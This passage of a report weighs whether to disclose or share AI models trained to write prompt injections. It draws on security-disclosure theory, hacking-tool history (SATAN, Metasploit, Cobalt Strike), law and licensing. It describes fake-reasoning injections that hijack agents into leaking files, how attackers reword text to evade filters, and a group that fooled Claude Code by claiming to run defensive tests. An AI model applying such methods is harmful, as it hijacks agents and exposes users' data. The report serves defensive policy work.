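Fake reasoning may have been easier to rediscover than most software flaws, because it is a general method and hundreds of teams in a contest were looking for weaknesses in the same model. Ye and colleagues add that OpenAI's models at the time wrote their reasoning in a distinctive style, which made it easy to imitate. But one rediscovered attack isn't enough to estimate how often attacks are rediscovered. GPT-Red may have found many other attacks that nobody outside OpenAI has thought of, and those would be the strongest reason to keep the model private.

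### When secrecy works

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why computer experts distrust secrecy and soldiers depend on it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, which depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He named each combination.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
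|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers who walk into a hidden minefield may not get a second chance, but hackers can probe a program thousands of times with little effort and learn from each failure. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire's model has a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Criminals can also probe AI agents repeatedly, by opening an account with the service their victims use and testing injections on their own agent, so a developer gains little by hoping that nobody will notice a weakness.

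Swire's case for disclosing weaknesses applies less strongly to an attacker model, because having GPT-Red's weights would spare criminals much of this probing. A developer could therefore accept that case and still withhold the model that found the weaknesses.

Swire's critics raised two points that also apply to agents. Aitel (2004), replying to him on a security mailing list, objected that people notice a stolen chair but may not know they've been hacked. The user of a hijacked agent may not know either, so defenders can't rely on victims to report attacks. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, pointed out that supporters of disclosure don't want to reveal every detail. Similarly, a developer can withhold a working attack and still warn others that models mistake imitated reasoning for their own.

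Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also informing attackers, and when no central authority can make them install a defence. OpenAI could write privately to each of the few leading AI laboratories, so they don't fit this description. But nobody has a list of the companies that run agents on downloaded models, so those companies do fit it. Swire's reasoning therefore supports telling the laboratories about an attack first and the public later.

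### Whether AI research is different

In 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing the full version of its language model GPT-2 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also used arguments from that field, saying that criminals would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was no real protection. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show how easy it was. One of them also complained that OpenAI was taking several months, while software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

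Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments suit software because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches most users automatically. Other people are also fairly likely to find the same flaw on their own. Where these conditions don't hold, publication may help attackers more than defenders. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

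The table applies their main tests to the fake chain-of-thought finding and to the weights of a trained attacker.

| Test | Typical software flaw | The finding that fake reasoning works | Weights of a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Yes, once the contest entry was public | A small attacker, probably; GPT-Red's equal, not soon |
| Can attackers apply it? | Easily, once someone writes an exploit | With some work | Easily at first; retraining takes more skill |
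| Would defenders get it anyway? | Sometimes | OpenAI did; others could read the contest entry | Large laboratories can train their own; small developers can't match GPT-Red |
| Is there a complete repair? | Usually | No, but retraining helps a lot | No; the attacker can be retrained too |
| Can the repair reach everyone? | Mostly, by automatic update | Only where the developer still controls the model | Only where each developer still controls its model |

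The main reason for their pessimism applies only partly to prompt injection. They were thinking of AI that deceives people, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. No company can issue an update that stops people trusting a familiar voice. Prompt injection deceives a model, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. But it is hard to make a replacement that doesn't have the same weakness.

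Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how easily defenders can turn knowledge of an attack into protection. Plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bomb shelter, so publishing them would help only the attacker. OpenAI, by contrast, uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models to resist injections. This makes the case for sharing an attacker stronger than the case for sharing most dangerous research. However, it supports sharing only with people who can retrain a model, and most companies that use agents can't.

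Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to produce it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what is published. An insight helps highly skilled people who nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who couldn't afford the training. GPT-Red's training cost so much that this last group includes almost everyone, even organised criminals who could easily afford to train a small attacker.

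Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common defence that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Their rule makes most sense for a model like GPT-Red, because so few organisations could build one that all of them could possibly hold back. It is harder to apply to a 4-billion-weight attacker, because a university team can't stop others from publishing one. If only that team withholds its model, it might deprive defenders of a useful tool without keeping a similar one from criminals.

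Their framework covers only the effects on security and leaves out other benefits of open research, such as faster scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories.

### Where the rules stop fitting

Disclosure deadlines are meant for cases where someone has found a particular flaw in a particular product. An attacker model is a tool for finding flaws, including flaws in products that don't exist yet. Before publishing one, its makers could run it against current agents and report every attack that worked, but they couldn't report the attacks that other people would find with it a year later. Vendors might deal with every reported attack within 90 days and still be unprepared for the model's release.

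Repairs are also less complete. A patch can remove a software flaw for good. Retraining only lowered the success rate of fake reasoning, from the 95% and more that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1 to under 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, a criminal would need on average

$$\frac{1}{0.95}\approx 1.05\quad\text{attempts per success before, and more than}\quad\frac{1}{0.10}=10\quad\text{after.}$$

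That makes a hijack at least nine times as expensive, which may be enough to make many frauds unprofitable. But there is no obvious point at which a vendor can call the flaw repaired and the finder can safely publish. MIT Technology Review reports a similar pattern for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. More than 90% worked against GPT-5, and just under 23% still worked against GPT-5.6.

The improvement also took a long time by software standards. OpenAI had the contest entry by September 2025. That November it released GPT-5.1, which failed almost every time in OpenAI's own tests. The attack success rate of less than 10% is for a model released in July 2026, more than nine months after the contest results. OpenAI gives no figures for the models in between, so most of the improvement may have come earlier. Even so, a 90-day deadline starting from the contest results would have expired in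 December, only weeks after OpenAI released a model that was still highly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Ye and colleagues doubt that retraining has removed the cause. They say the leading closed models now mostly resist fake reasoning, but seem to do so by discounting text that doesn't read like their own reasoning. An attacker can keep rewording the text until the model accepts it. Retraining may also have a side effect that few software patches have. A model that discounts its own reasoning may stop acting on it consistently, and then people who read the reasoning can't rely on it to explain what the model did.

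Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a closer parallel from outside computing. In 2003, a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to install locks that had no master key, which was expensive and less convenient. The researcher had followed the customs of his own field, where repairs are cheap. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because they were thinking of buildings whose owners would never change the locks.

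An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so a single finding can concern many vendors. Because they won't all finish retraining at the same time, the finder has to choose between publishing before the slower vendors are ready, which exposes their customers, and waiting for the slowest, which leaves the other vendors' customers without a warning in the meantime. Software researchers have the same problem when many products share a piece of code, but those vendors can usually install the same patch, while each AI developer has to retrain and test its own model.

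Some models will never be repaired. In Ye and colleagues' test of harmful requests, fake reasoning worked more than 80% of the time on both GPT-OSS models. OpenAI can release a better open-weight model, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Companies may also stay on an older hosted model because they have built a product around it. A longer delay before publication helps these users only if they are warned and use the time to switch to another model or limit what their agents may do.

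### What earlier disclosure would have changed

OpenAI could have warned other developers as soon as GPT-Red found the attack. OpenAI has not published the date of that discovery, so it is unclear how much time a warning would have given them. If GPT-Red found the attack well before the contest, rivals could have begun retraining months before any outsider described it. A warning shortly before the contest would have gained them very little time, because Ye and Cui's entry was about to make the idea public.

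After the contest, other laboratories had a fair chance of knowing about the attack. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, calls Ye and Cui's entry his favourite and reports that it came with code and that the attack also worked on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. The winners presented their work at a symposium where an Anthropic safety researcher was one of the opening speakers. The basic idea was no longer secret, though none of this proves that Anthropic or anyone else acted on it.

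OpenAI could still have told its rivals how serious the problem was. The contest entry concerned an open-weight model and o4-mini. A rival that had seen OpenAI's results for GPT-5.1 in late 2025 would have had a much better reason to test its own products at once. That might have left fewer agents vulnerable for several months. Nobody can quantify the benefit, because neither team has published attack success rates for Claude or Gemini.

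By July 2026, Ye and colleagues considered most leading closed models resistant, so earlier notice would probably not have made a lasting difference to the largest developers. It could have mattered more to companies running agents on GPT-OSS or other open-weight models, but a private message to a few laboratories would not have reached them. These companies needed to know that a fake line of reasoning on a web page could make an agent give away a file, so they could keep secret files out of the agent's reach.

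OpenAI also had reasons to wait. An early public warning would have drawn criminals' attention to its own customers while GPT-5.1 was nearly defenceless. A private warning would have avoided that risk but helped competitors. Swire considered this kind of competitive motive in a later article. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he separated the question of whether disclosure improves security from whether it helps a company beat its rivals. A company that warns others about an attack takes on the burden of the warning, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors' customers. A rule requiring every laboratory to give such warnings would make the exchange fairer, because each would also receive them.

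### What still carries over

Four parts of software disclosure remain useful for attacks an attacker model finds: notice to vendors, a deadline, a known contact point and legal protection for researchers. The deadline needs the most change. It could require the finder to publish a general description and the measured success rates after a fixed time, even if the attacks still sometimes worked. This would give vendors a reason to hurry and let customers decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The finder could hold back working examples for longer, as Project Zero does with technical details.

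Proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems already include most of this. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes one from Shayne Longpre and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions. It has a standard report form, with rules of good faith such as doing no harm to users. It also asks companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow the rules. The proposal includes a central clearing house, called a Disclosure Coordination Center, because a flaw in one system often turns up in others built in a similar way. Longpre says people currently either email a developer and hear nothing more or shame it on social media.

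The safe harbour matters a great deal for research on attacker models because, to a company, training one against its model looks like crime. A company could protect itself by asking researchers to register an account before they start. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) examines AI vendors' policies on points that include safe harbour, prompt injection and the rules on publication. A safe harbour that covers ordinary software bugs but not prompt injection would not protect a team like Ye's.

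A working version of the shared reporting system appeared in 2026. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found that researchers often don't know what to report or where, and that the organisations receiving reports rarely pass them on. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling. Their system needs as few as six pieces of information and prepares a single report for every developer, security body and incident database the finder selects.

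A system like FLARE-AI would have suited the fake chain-of-thought attack well. Ye and Cui told OpenAI about the attack through their contest entry, but nobody was responsible for telling other developers. With such a system, the same description could have gone to every developer whose models write out their reasoning. It would not settle what to do with an attacker model, because a report describes a flaw that someone has already found. FLARE-AI is also still a demonstration. When it opened in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it, so a team that found a similar attack that month would still have had to contact most developers itself.

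## What do the history of published hacking tools and the law on them show?

Disclosure rules deal with single flaws, but an attacker model is a tool that keeps finding new ones. It is more like offensive security tools, which testers use to break into systems with the owner's permission and criminals use without it. SATAN was free to anyone who wanted it. Metasploit's developers publish working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Cobalt Strike's owners sell it only to customers they have vetted, but criminals use it anyway.

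### SATAN

SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) probed computers over a network and listed the known weaknesses it found. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced it in March 1995 and released it free on the internet on 5 April. They wanted administrators to test their own systems and fix the weaknesses. But the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of break-ins, warned that SATAN could also probe machines outside the user's organisation.

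On the day Farmer released SATAN, The Independent repeated an industry newspaper's comparison of the release to mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes. According to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), the security expert Donn Parker feared that the internet was about to be "completely wrecked". Farmer also expected the tool to do serious damage to some people, but he published it because he thought it would push complacent administrators to fix their systems. Keeping it secret had already failed, since the hacker Kevin Mitnick had stolen a copy. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the project, as Gallivan reported in *InternetWorld Diary*.

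People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. Two days after its release, Klaus (1995) made fun of the fears in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* and argued that the program needed more memory than most hackers' computers had, but many university computers could run it easily, and Klaus had a competing scanner, ISS. Even so, a month after the release, Parker himself conceded that his predictions hadn't come true, though he still thought they would.

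The best evidence on what followed comes from *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995* (Howard, 1997), which studied 4,299 incidents reported to the Carnegie Mellon team. The records mention SATAN in 21 incidents, about 0.5%, and ISS in 93. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) reports that the number of incidents grew by 41% to 62% a year until 1994, then fell slightly in 1995, the year SATAN came out.

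An exceptional burst of attacks in February 1994 may explain the fall, so it doesn't show that SATAN made the internet safer. The 21 incidents are probably an undercount, since the records include a tool's name in only 18% of all cases. The records also end less than nine months after SATAN's release. Still, they contain no sign of the disaster that Parker predicted.

Parker was right that a free scanner could help intruders. CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (1995) reports that intruders had taken full control of many systems with the help of ISS scans. It also lists where to download ISS and suggests that readers test their own sites with it. Intruders had been using ISS since 1993, so SATAN probably added little to what they could already do.

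The benefit to defenders is harder to measure, because nobody counted the flaws that SATAN led administrators to fix. In 1996, Farmer used SATAN to check thousands of websites and found unpatched flaws that the sites' administrators could have found by running the same program for free.

SATAN is a reasonable comparison for a small attack model from a university, because criminals can already get similar code, but a poor one for GPT-Red, because nobody has published an attack model known to be as strong.

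### Metasploit

Metasploit, which appeared in 2003, went further than SATAN. It is a free collection of exploits with a common set of controls. The user picks an exploit, a target, and the program to run on the target if the exploit works. Testers use it to prove to a client that a flaw is dangerous or to check that a repair has worked. Companies with money could already buy similar products, so Metasploit mainly helped people who couldn't afford them.

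Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, tried to measure how attackers used Metasploit. They had nearly four years of recordings from honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users, at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They ran the exploits from version 2 of Metasploit against an identical decoy in a laboratory, saved the network traffic, and searched the recordings for the same patterns. Of about 150,000 groups of similar attacks, 19,000 matched.

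Many of those matches were probably coincidences, because other programs can probe a computer in the same way. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier therefore kept only the groups, about 700 of them, whose activity peaked within five days of the exploit's appearance in Metasploit. Attacks in these groups were most common from the day before publication to two days after it, with the highest number on the day after, and then quickly died down. The researchers had expected novices, whose attacks would build up as word spread, but they concluded that a small number of determined people were trying each new exploit almost immediately.

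The study kept only groups that peaked close to publication, which guaranteed a peak there and so produced part of this result. That selection doesn't explain why the activity was concentrated in about four days of an 11-day window, so there was probably some real response to publication. But news of the flaw itself may have caused some of the attacks, and the study can't separate that effect from Metasploit's. The decoys also recorded only attempted attacks, so nobody can work out from them how many extra people Metasploit harmed.

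The effect of publication can vary widely. The 100,000-fold rise that Bilge and Dumitraş reported was the top of their range, and they studied the disclosure of flaws rather than the release of tools. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, cites estimates that attackers exploit only about 15% of disclosed flaws. He also describes a study of flaws that attackers had exploited before they were public, in which two flaws accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen each. With differences this large, an average would be of very little help to a developer trying to predict the effect of a particular release.

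None of these studies measured how many attacks Metasploit prevented by helping system owners find and fix flaws, so they can't settle whether publishing it did more good than harm.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012 and imitates what intruders do once they are inside a network. The tester installs a small program on one machine and controls it from a server elsewhere. Unlike Metasploit, it is a commercial product, and its owners vet buyers. Criminals got around this vetting by obtaining pirated and unlicensed copies, which are traded on illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

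By 2023, investigators had linked ransomware that criminals spread using the copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The criminals might have used another tool if they hadn't had Cobalt Strike, so the count doesn't measure how much harm the product added.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced legal and technical action to remove illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate product. Microsoft's partners were Fortra, the security firm that had bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share warnings about attacks. Microsoft's earlier cases had instead targeted the servers that controlled a particular kind of malware. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft partners with Fortra and Health-ISAC to fight Cobalt Strike abuse* reports that Microsoft obtained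 a US court order and that the case included copyright claims.

The partners later seized more than 200 web domains, most of them under US jurisdiction, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In June 2024, police joined the effort with Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. Police gave internet companies in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses linked to criminal use of Cobalt Strike. The companies had taken down 593 of them, or 86%, by the end of the week.

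Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike fell by 80% over two years. By then, illegal servers stayed online for less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra credited much of this progress to an automated process for finding and verifying the servers and notifying their hosting companies.

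Fortra has a commercial interest in this result, and its figure covers only the copies that people found in use. The figure also doesn't show that attacks fell by 80%, because criminals can switch to other tools, such as the free Sliver, and some had begun doing so before the court case. Even so, a large fall in the use of a popular tool probably means that criminals lost some time and money.

The campaign began 11 years after Cobalt Strike came out, and was needed because vetting customers hadn't kept the tool away from criminals. But selling it under a restrictive licence made the campaign possible. Fortra owned the copyright, so almost anyone running a copy without its permission was breaking the law. Metasploit's developers couldn't have brought the same case, because they had given everyone permission to copy their work.

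A stolen attacker model would be harder to track down than Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike's servers have to be reachable over the internet, so investigators can search for them. A criminal can run an attacker model on a computer that never contacts the victim and send the injections it writes from an ordinary email account, so investigators would see the messages but not the model.

### The argument among practitioners

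Security specialists still disagree about publishing such tools. In 1995, Parker wanted careful, centralised control over who received SATAN. Farmer replied that controlled distribution doesn't work and that his opponents believed some knowledge was too powerful for ordinary people.

Many of today's critics investigate break-ins. They complain that free tools save criminals the cost of developing their own. A gang that can download a reliable program needs fewer skilled members and can spend its money on finding victims. It is also harder to tell who carried out an attack when criminals and testers use the same software. These critics often accept that testers need strong tools but see no reason to give those tools to everyone.

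Many testers answer that companies can't know whether their defences work until someone tests those defences with a realistic attack. If only large firms could get the tools, small organisations would have to trust their vendors' claims. They also argue that without public tools, criminals would buy or write private ones, which defenders couldn't study. Security companies can at least learn to detect a public tool.

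Each side is right about some releases. If criminals already have an equivalent, as they did when SATAN appeared, publication does little harm and gives defenders something to test with. If a tool saves criminals months of skilled work, the critics have the better argument, unless defenders can use it just as quickly. How quickly they can do so depends partly on the size of their organisation. A bank may test a new exploit on the day it appears, while a small clinic may not hear of it for months.

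Developers can reduce the disagreement over publishing a hacking tool by also publishing ways to detect it. Similarly, the makers of an attacker model could train a filter on its injections and release the filter before the model. However, a criminal who later got the model could use the filter to practice evading detection.

### Misuse of AI-driven testing tools

Since 2025, developers have published testing tools in which a language model decides what to try and runs other security programs. One of them, HexStrike AI, connects a model to more than 150 such programs. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix products, and that some claimed to have succeeded. Forum users may exaggerate, so their posts are better evidence of interest than of successful attacks.

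Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The group had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and it relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Anthropic could investigate and close the accounts because the model ran on its own service.

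In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that someone with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries. Team Cymru, a company that tracks criminal infrastructure, later linked the campaign to CyberStrikeAI, an openly published AI testing tool. The intruder exploited weak passwords and exposed login pages, so good basic security would have stopped much of it.

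These cases show that attackers will pick up published AI tools soon after release, as they did with Metasploit's exploits. They are weaker evidence of how much a model trained for prompt injection would help attackers, because the language models in these cases planned attacks and operated conventional software. None of the reports describes a model trained to hijack other agents.

### How an attacker model differs from these tools

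Published tools leave signatures, which are recognisable patterns in files or network traffic. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier could look for Metasploit in their recordings only because each exploit produced a pattern they could reproduce in a laboratory. Signatures can be unreliable, and one exploit in their study matched more than 3,000 groups of attacks. But once somebody has seen an attack, its signature lets companies that have never seen it block it.

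An attacker model can weaken this kind of protection by writing a different message each time. Suppose 1,000 companies share reports, and each report lets all of them block one exact text. If a criminal sends every company the same injection, they can all block it after the first report. If the criminal sends 200 different injections, each to five companies, one report protects at most four other companies. Real filters can also recognise similar texts, so they would do better than in this example.

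Defenders could also use a published attacker model to generate thousands of injections, then train a filter to recognise them. This would probably work well against a model like RL-Hammer that often repeats one pattern. The protection might not last if criminals then retrained the model against the filter.

Attacker models differ from older hacking tools partly in degree. Cobalt Strike's users can change how its traffic looks, and many criminals do so to avoid detection, but this takes some skill and the new settings soon produce signatures of their own. An attacker model could reword every message with almost no effort.

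An exploit also stops working on a machine once the owner installs the right patch, but many owners don't do so promptly. Allodi reports that attackers keep using the same exploit for up to two or three years before replacing it on a large scale. A copy of an attacker model that isn't updated would similarly become less effective as companies moved to newer agents.

However, criminals can retrain the model, as Yin and colleagues did for Muse Spark 1.2, without waiting for someone to discover a new flaw. If they can do so without the developer noticing, the weights will stay useful for longer than an exploit.

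It might be fairer to compare an attacker model with Metasploit as a whole than with one of its exploits. Metasploit's developers also update it, but they add new exploits in public, so defenders receive each one at the same time as criminals and can immediately write a signature for it. If a criminal retrained an attacker model in private, defenders would learn about the improved version only from its attacks, if they noticed them at all.

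### What the law covers

Many countries restrict hacking tools under the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Article 6 requires members to criminalise making or distributing a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, including illegal access and damage to data. To be guilty, a person must act without right and intend somebody to use the device for such a crime. The article excludes tools made for other purposes, such as authorised testing or the protection of a computer system. Countries can also opt out of much of the article.

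An attacker model could plausibly count as such a device. The weights are data, but with ordinary software they form a working program, and someone has trained them specifically to hijack agents. It shouldn't matter much that the output is text, because an injection that makes an agent delete files can cause the damage the convention is meant to prevent. Researchers who publish an attacker to improve defences would still have a strong answer, since they don't intend anyone to use it for crime, but a person who sold the same weights on a criminal forum would have a much weaker one.

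British law is stricter in one respect, because section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an article while believing that it is likely to be used for a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want that. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form", which seems broad enough to cover weights, training code and even a file of example attacks.

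Section 3A has no explicit exception for authorised testing. Official guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether an article has widespread legitimate uses and whether its maker developed it solely for crime. The guidance should protect most researchers, but it isn't part of the Act. If a team in Britain wrote that criminals would probably use its model, and not just that they conceivably could, a prosecutor might quote the statement as evidence of what the team believed.

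The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to put under export controls, and each country applies it through its own laws. Since 2013, its lists have covered systems and software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software". Intrusion software evades detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then takes data, changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

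The last part sounds much like prompt injection, but the controls were written with conventional malware in mind. Wassenaar defines software as one or more programs, and an injection is usually a few sentences in ordinary language. If those sentences don't count as software, a model that writes them doesn't create intrusion software. Someone could argue that they do, because an agent turns them into actions much as a computer carries out a program. A model like GPT-Red, which can also write programs that generate attacks, would be closer to the existing definition.

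In 2017, the member countries added an exemption for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. It lets researchers send technical information about a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. This would help a team reporting injections to a foreign developer. But the exemption covers technical knowledge, not the controlled software itself, so it might not cover sending that developer the attacker model's weights.

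Wassenaar's controls also exclude software in the public domain, which anyone may pass on. A team could therefore need a licence to send its attacker privately to a foreign laboratory, but not to publish the same weights. This could encourage a team to publish even if it thought limited sharing was safer.

No court or export authority appears to have ruled on whether these laws cover a model that writes prompt injections. For most published research, the requirement of criminal intent or belief probably matters more than the definition of a program or device. A company that wants to sell such a model faces more uncertainty, because it must judge its customers' intentions as well as its own.

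### Platform rules and licences

People who publish hacking tools usually have to deal with the hosting website's rules long before they face a court. In March 2021, while criminals were attacking thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, GitHub removed code that exploited the same flaws. Many researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. That June, GitHub changed its policy to explicitly allow exploits and other dual-use security research. It still bans using its site to support an ongoing attack and can restrict access to code that criminals are abusing on a large scale.

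Under these rules, the code for an attacker model built at a university can normally stay on GitHub. If criminals started using the code widely, GitHub could limit access to it or take it down.

Hugging Face hosts model weights as well as code. It bars unlawful and malicious material and can disable a model that it considers harmful. In 2022, it disabled GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. Copies survived elsewhere, but removal can still reduce casual use, because fewer people will look for a model on obscure websites than on Hugging Face. It does little against an organised group that downloaded the weights on the first day, as Metasploit's history suggests such groups may well do.

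A developer can also attach a non-commercial licence to an attack model, like the one on part of AutoInject's code. Criminals are likely to ignore such a licence, but it can stop a law-abiding company from selling the model or using it in a paid service and, depending on the wording, from testing its own products with it.

The Cobalt Strike case suggests that a developer whose licence restricts who can use a model may be able to ask a website or a court to remove unauthorised copies, without first proving that anyone has used them in an attack. This may not work for weights, because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects them. The developer would also have to find the copies, and a criminal can keep one on a private computer.

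A licence that bans harmful uses but allows commercial testing would suit defenders better. Some AI developers already use such licences for their models. A small company could then test its agent without asking permission, but the licence would be no easier to enforce against criminals.

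## Can an attacker be shared without being published?

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*. Other developers could still get some benefit from such a model without its owner publishing the weights immediately. The table lists seven ways to share an attacker, roughly from most closed to most open.

| Option | What defenders get | What can leak | Who decides |
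|---|---|---|---|
| Private reports to vendors | Attacks that worked on their own product | The reported attacks | The attacker's owner |
| Shared collection of attacks | Material for testing and training | Every attack in the collection | Whoever holds the collection |
| Hosted testing | Findings about their own agent | Injections, if the service returns them | The service's operator |
| Query access for vetted researchers | Attacks on new targets and defences | Enough injections to train a copy | The owner, or an outside panel |
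| Weights lent to an institute or evaluator | Independent tests of many companies' agents | The whole model | The owner and the borrower |
| Release after a delay | The whole model, once newer agents resist it better | The whole model, to everyone | The owner |
| Release of a weaker or older attacker | A tool that anyone can run and study | A starting point for a stronger attacker | The owner |

### Private reports and shared collections

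With a private report, only the vendor learns of the attack. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

The 50% rule saves OpenAI from investigating thousands of flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could make money for a criminal who sends them in bulk.

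Private reports also cover only the agents that the attacker's owner has tested, and testing another company's agent usually requires permission. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, bans such tests without prior approval in its *Red Teaming* policy because most providers' terms don't support them.

A shared collection can reach more defenders. Gray Swan ran the competition whose scenarios OpenAI later reused to test GPT-Red, and then had to decide who should get the resulting collection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. To count as a success, an attack usually had to hijack the agent and leave no sign of this in the agent's final reply to the user.

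Gray Swan published the scenarios and the scoring system, but only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which had worked on a Qwen model and on none of the closed models. Each participating laboratory receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receive everything. Other developers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on its full benchmark and get the result without receiving the attacks.

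Dziemian (2026) argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that the 95 published attacks are safe to release because they don't compromise closed models, and that withholding the rest keeps them useful for future tests. The first reason doesn't account for companies that run agents on Qwen, where the published attacks did work.

The team also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Those that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, so the percentages for them are rough, but the difference is large enough to be useful. An owner deciding which attacks to guard most closely could start with those that beat the most robust models.

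The same result shows a drawback of giving each laboratory only the attacks on its own models. The attacks on Opus 4.5 also threaten other companies' customers, but Anthropic is the only laboratory that receives them. CAISI has the full data and could warn Anthropic's rivals. However, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* instead describes plans to use the data to improve its own tests and advise on future competitions.

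*LLMail-Inject* (2025), an earlier contest, published all 208,095 unique attacks that 839 people submitted against a simulated email assistant. Publishing the whole collection helps researchers who have no ties to a laboratory or a government, but also makes it available to criminals. Gray Swan's arrangement gives those researchers only 95 attacks on one model.

### Hosted testing

In hosted testing, the attacker stays on its owner's machines. A customer connects an agent and receives a report on how it failed.

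OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service of this kind for enterprise customers. It also recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool whose maker OpenAI has agreed to buy. The service probably doesn't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red describes the company's automated attackers as internal-only, and *Red teaming* still recommended Promptfoo after that announcement.

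Customers may submit only what they own or have express permission to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission to search open-source or other third-party code for flaws with the service. These rules should stop a customer from openly testing a stranger's product. But a criminal could build an agent that resembles the victim's, with the same model and common tools, and truthfully claim to own it. If the service returned working injections, some would probably work on the victim's agent too.

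A service can avoid much of this risk by describing the failure instead of handing over the text of the injection. It might report that the agent forwarded a private file after reading a calendar entry, then repeat the attack after the customer changes the agent's permissions. A developer who wants to train a model on the attacks would still need the text.

A company can offer an attacker's services without giving customers the model, as Gray Swan already does with its hosted attacker, Shade. Dziemian and colleagues class Shade as a learned attacker and report that developers have used it to evaluate frontier models. Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack* claims that Shade tests a customer's exact combination of model, tools, prompts and data, and that it draws on more than 1.8 million attempts from the company's competitions. These are sales claims, and nobody has published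 a comparison between Shade and GPT-Red.

### Query access and the problem of copying

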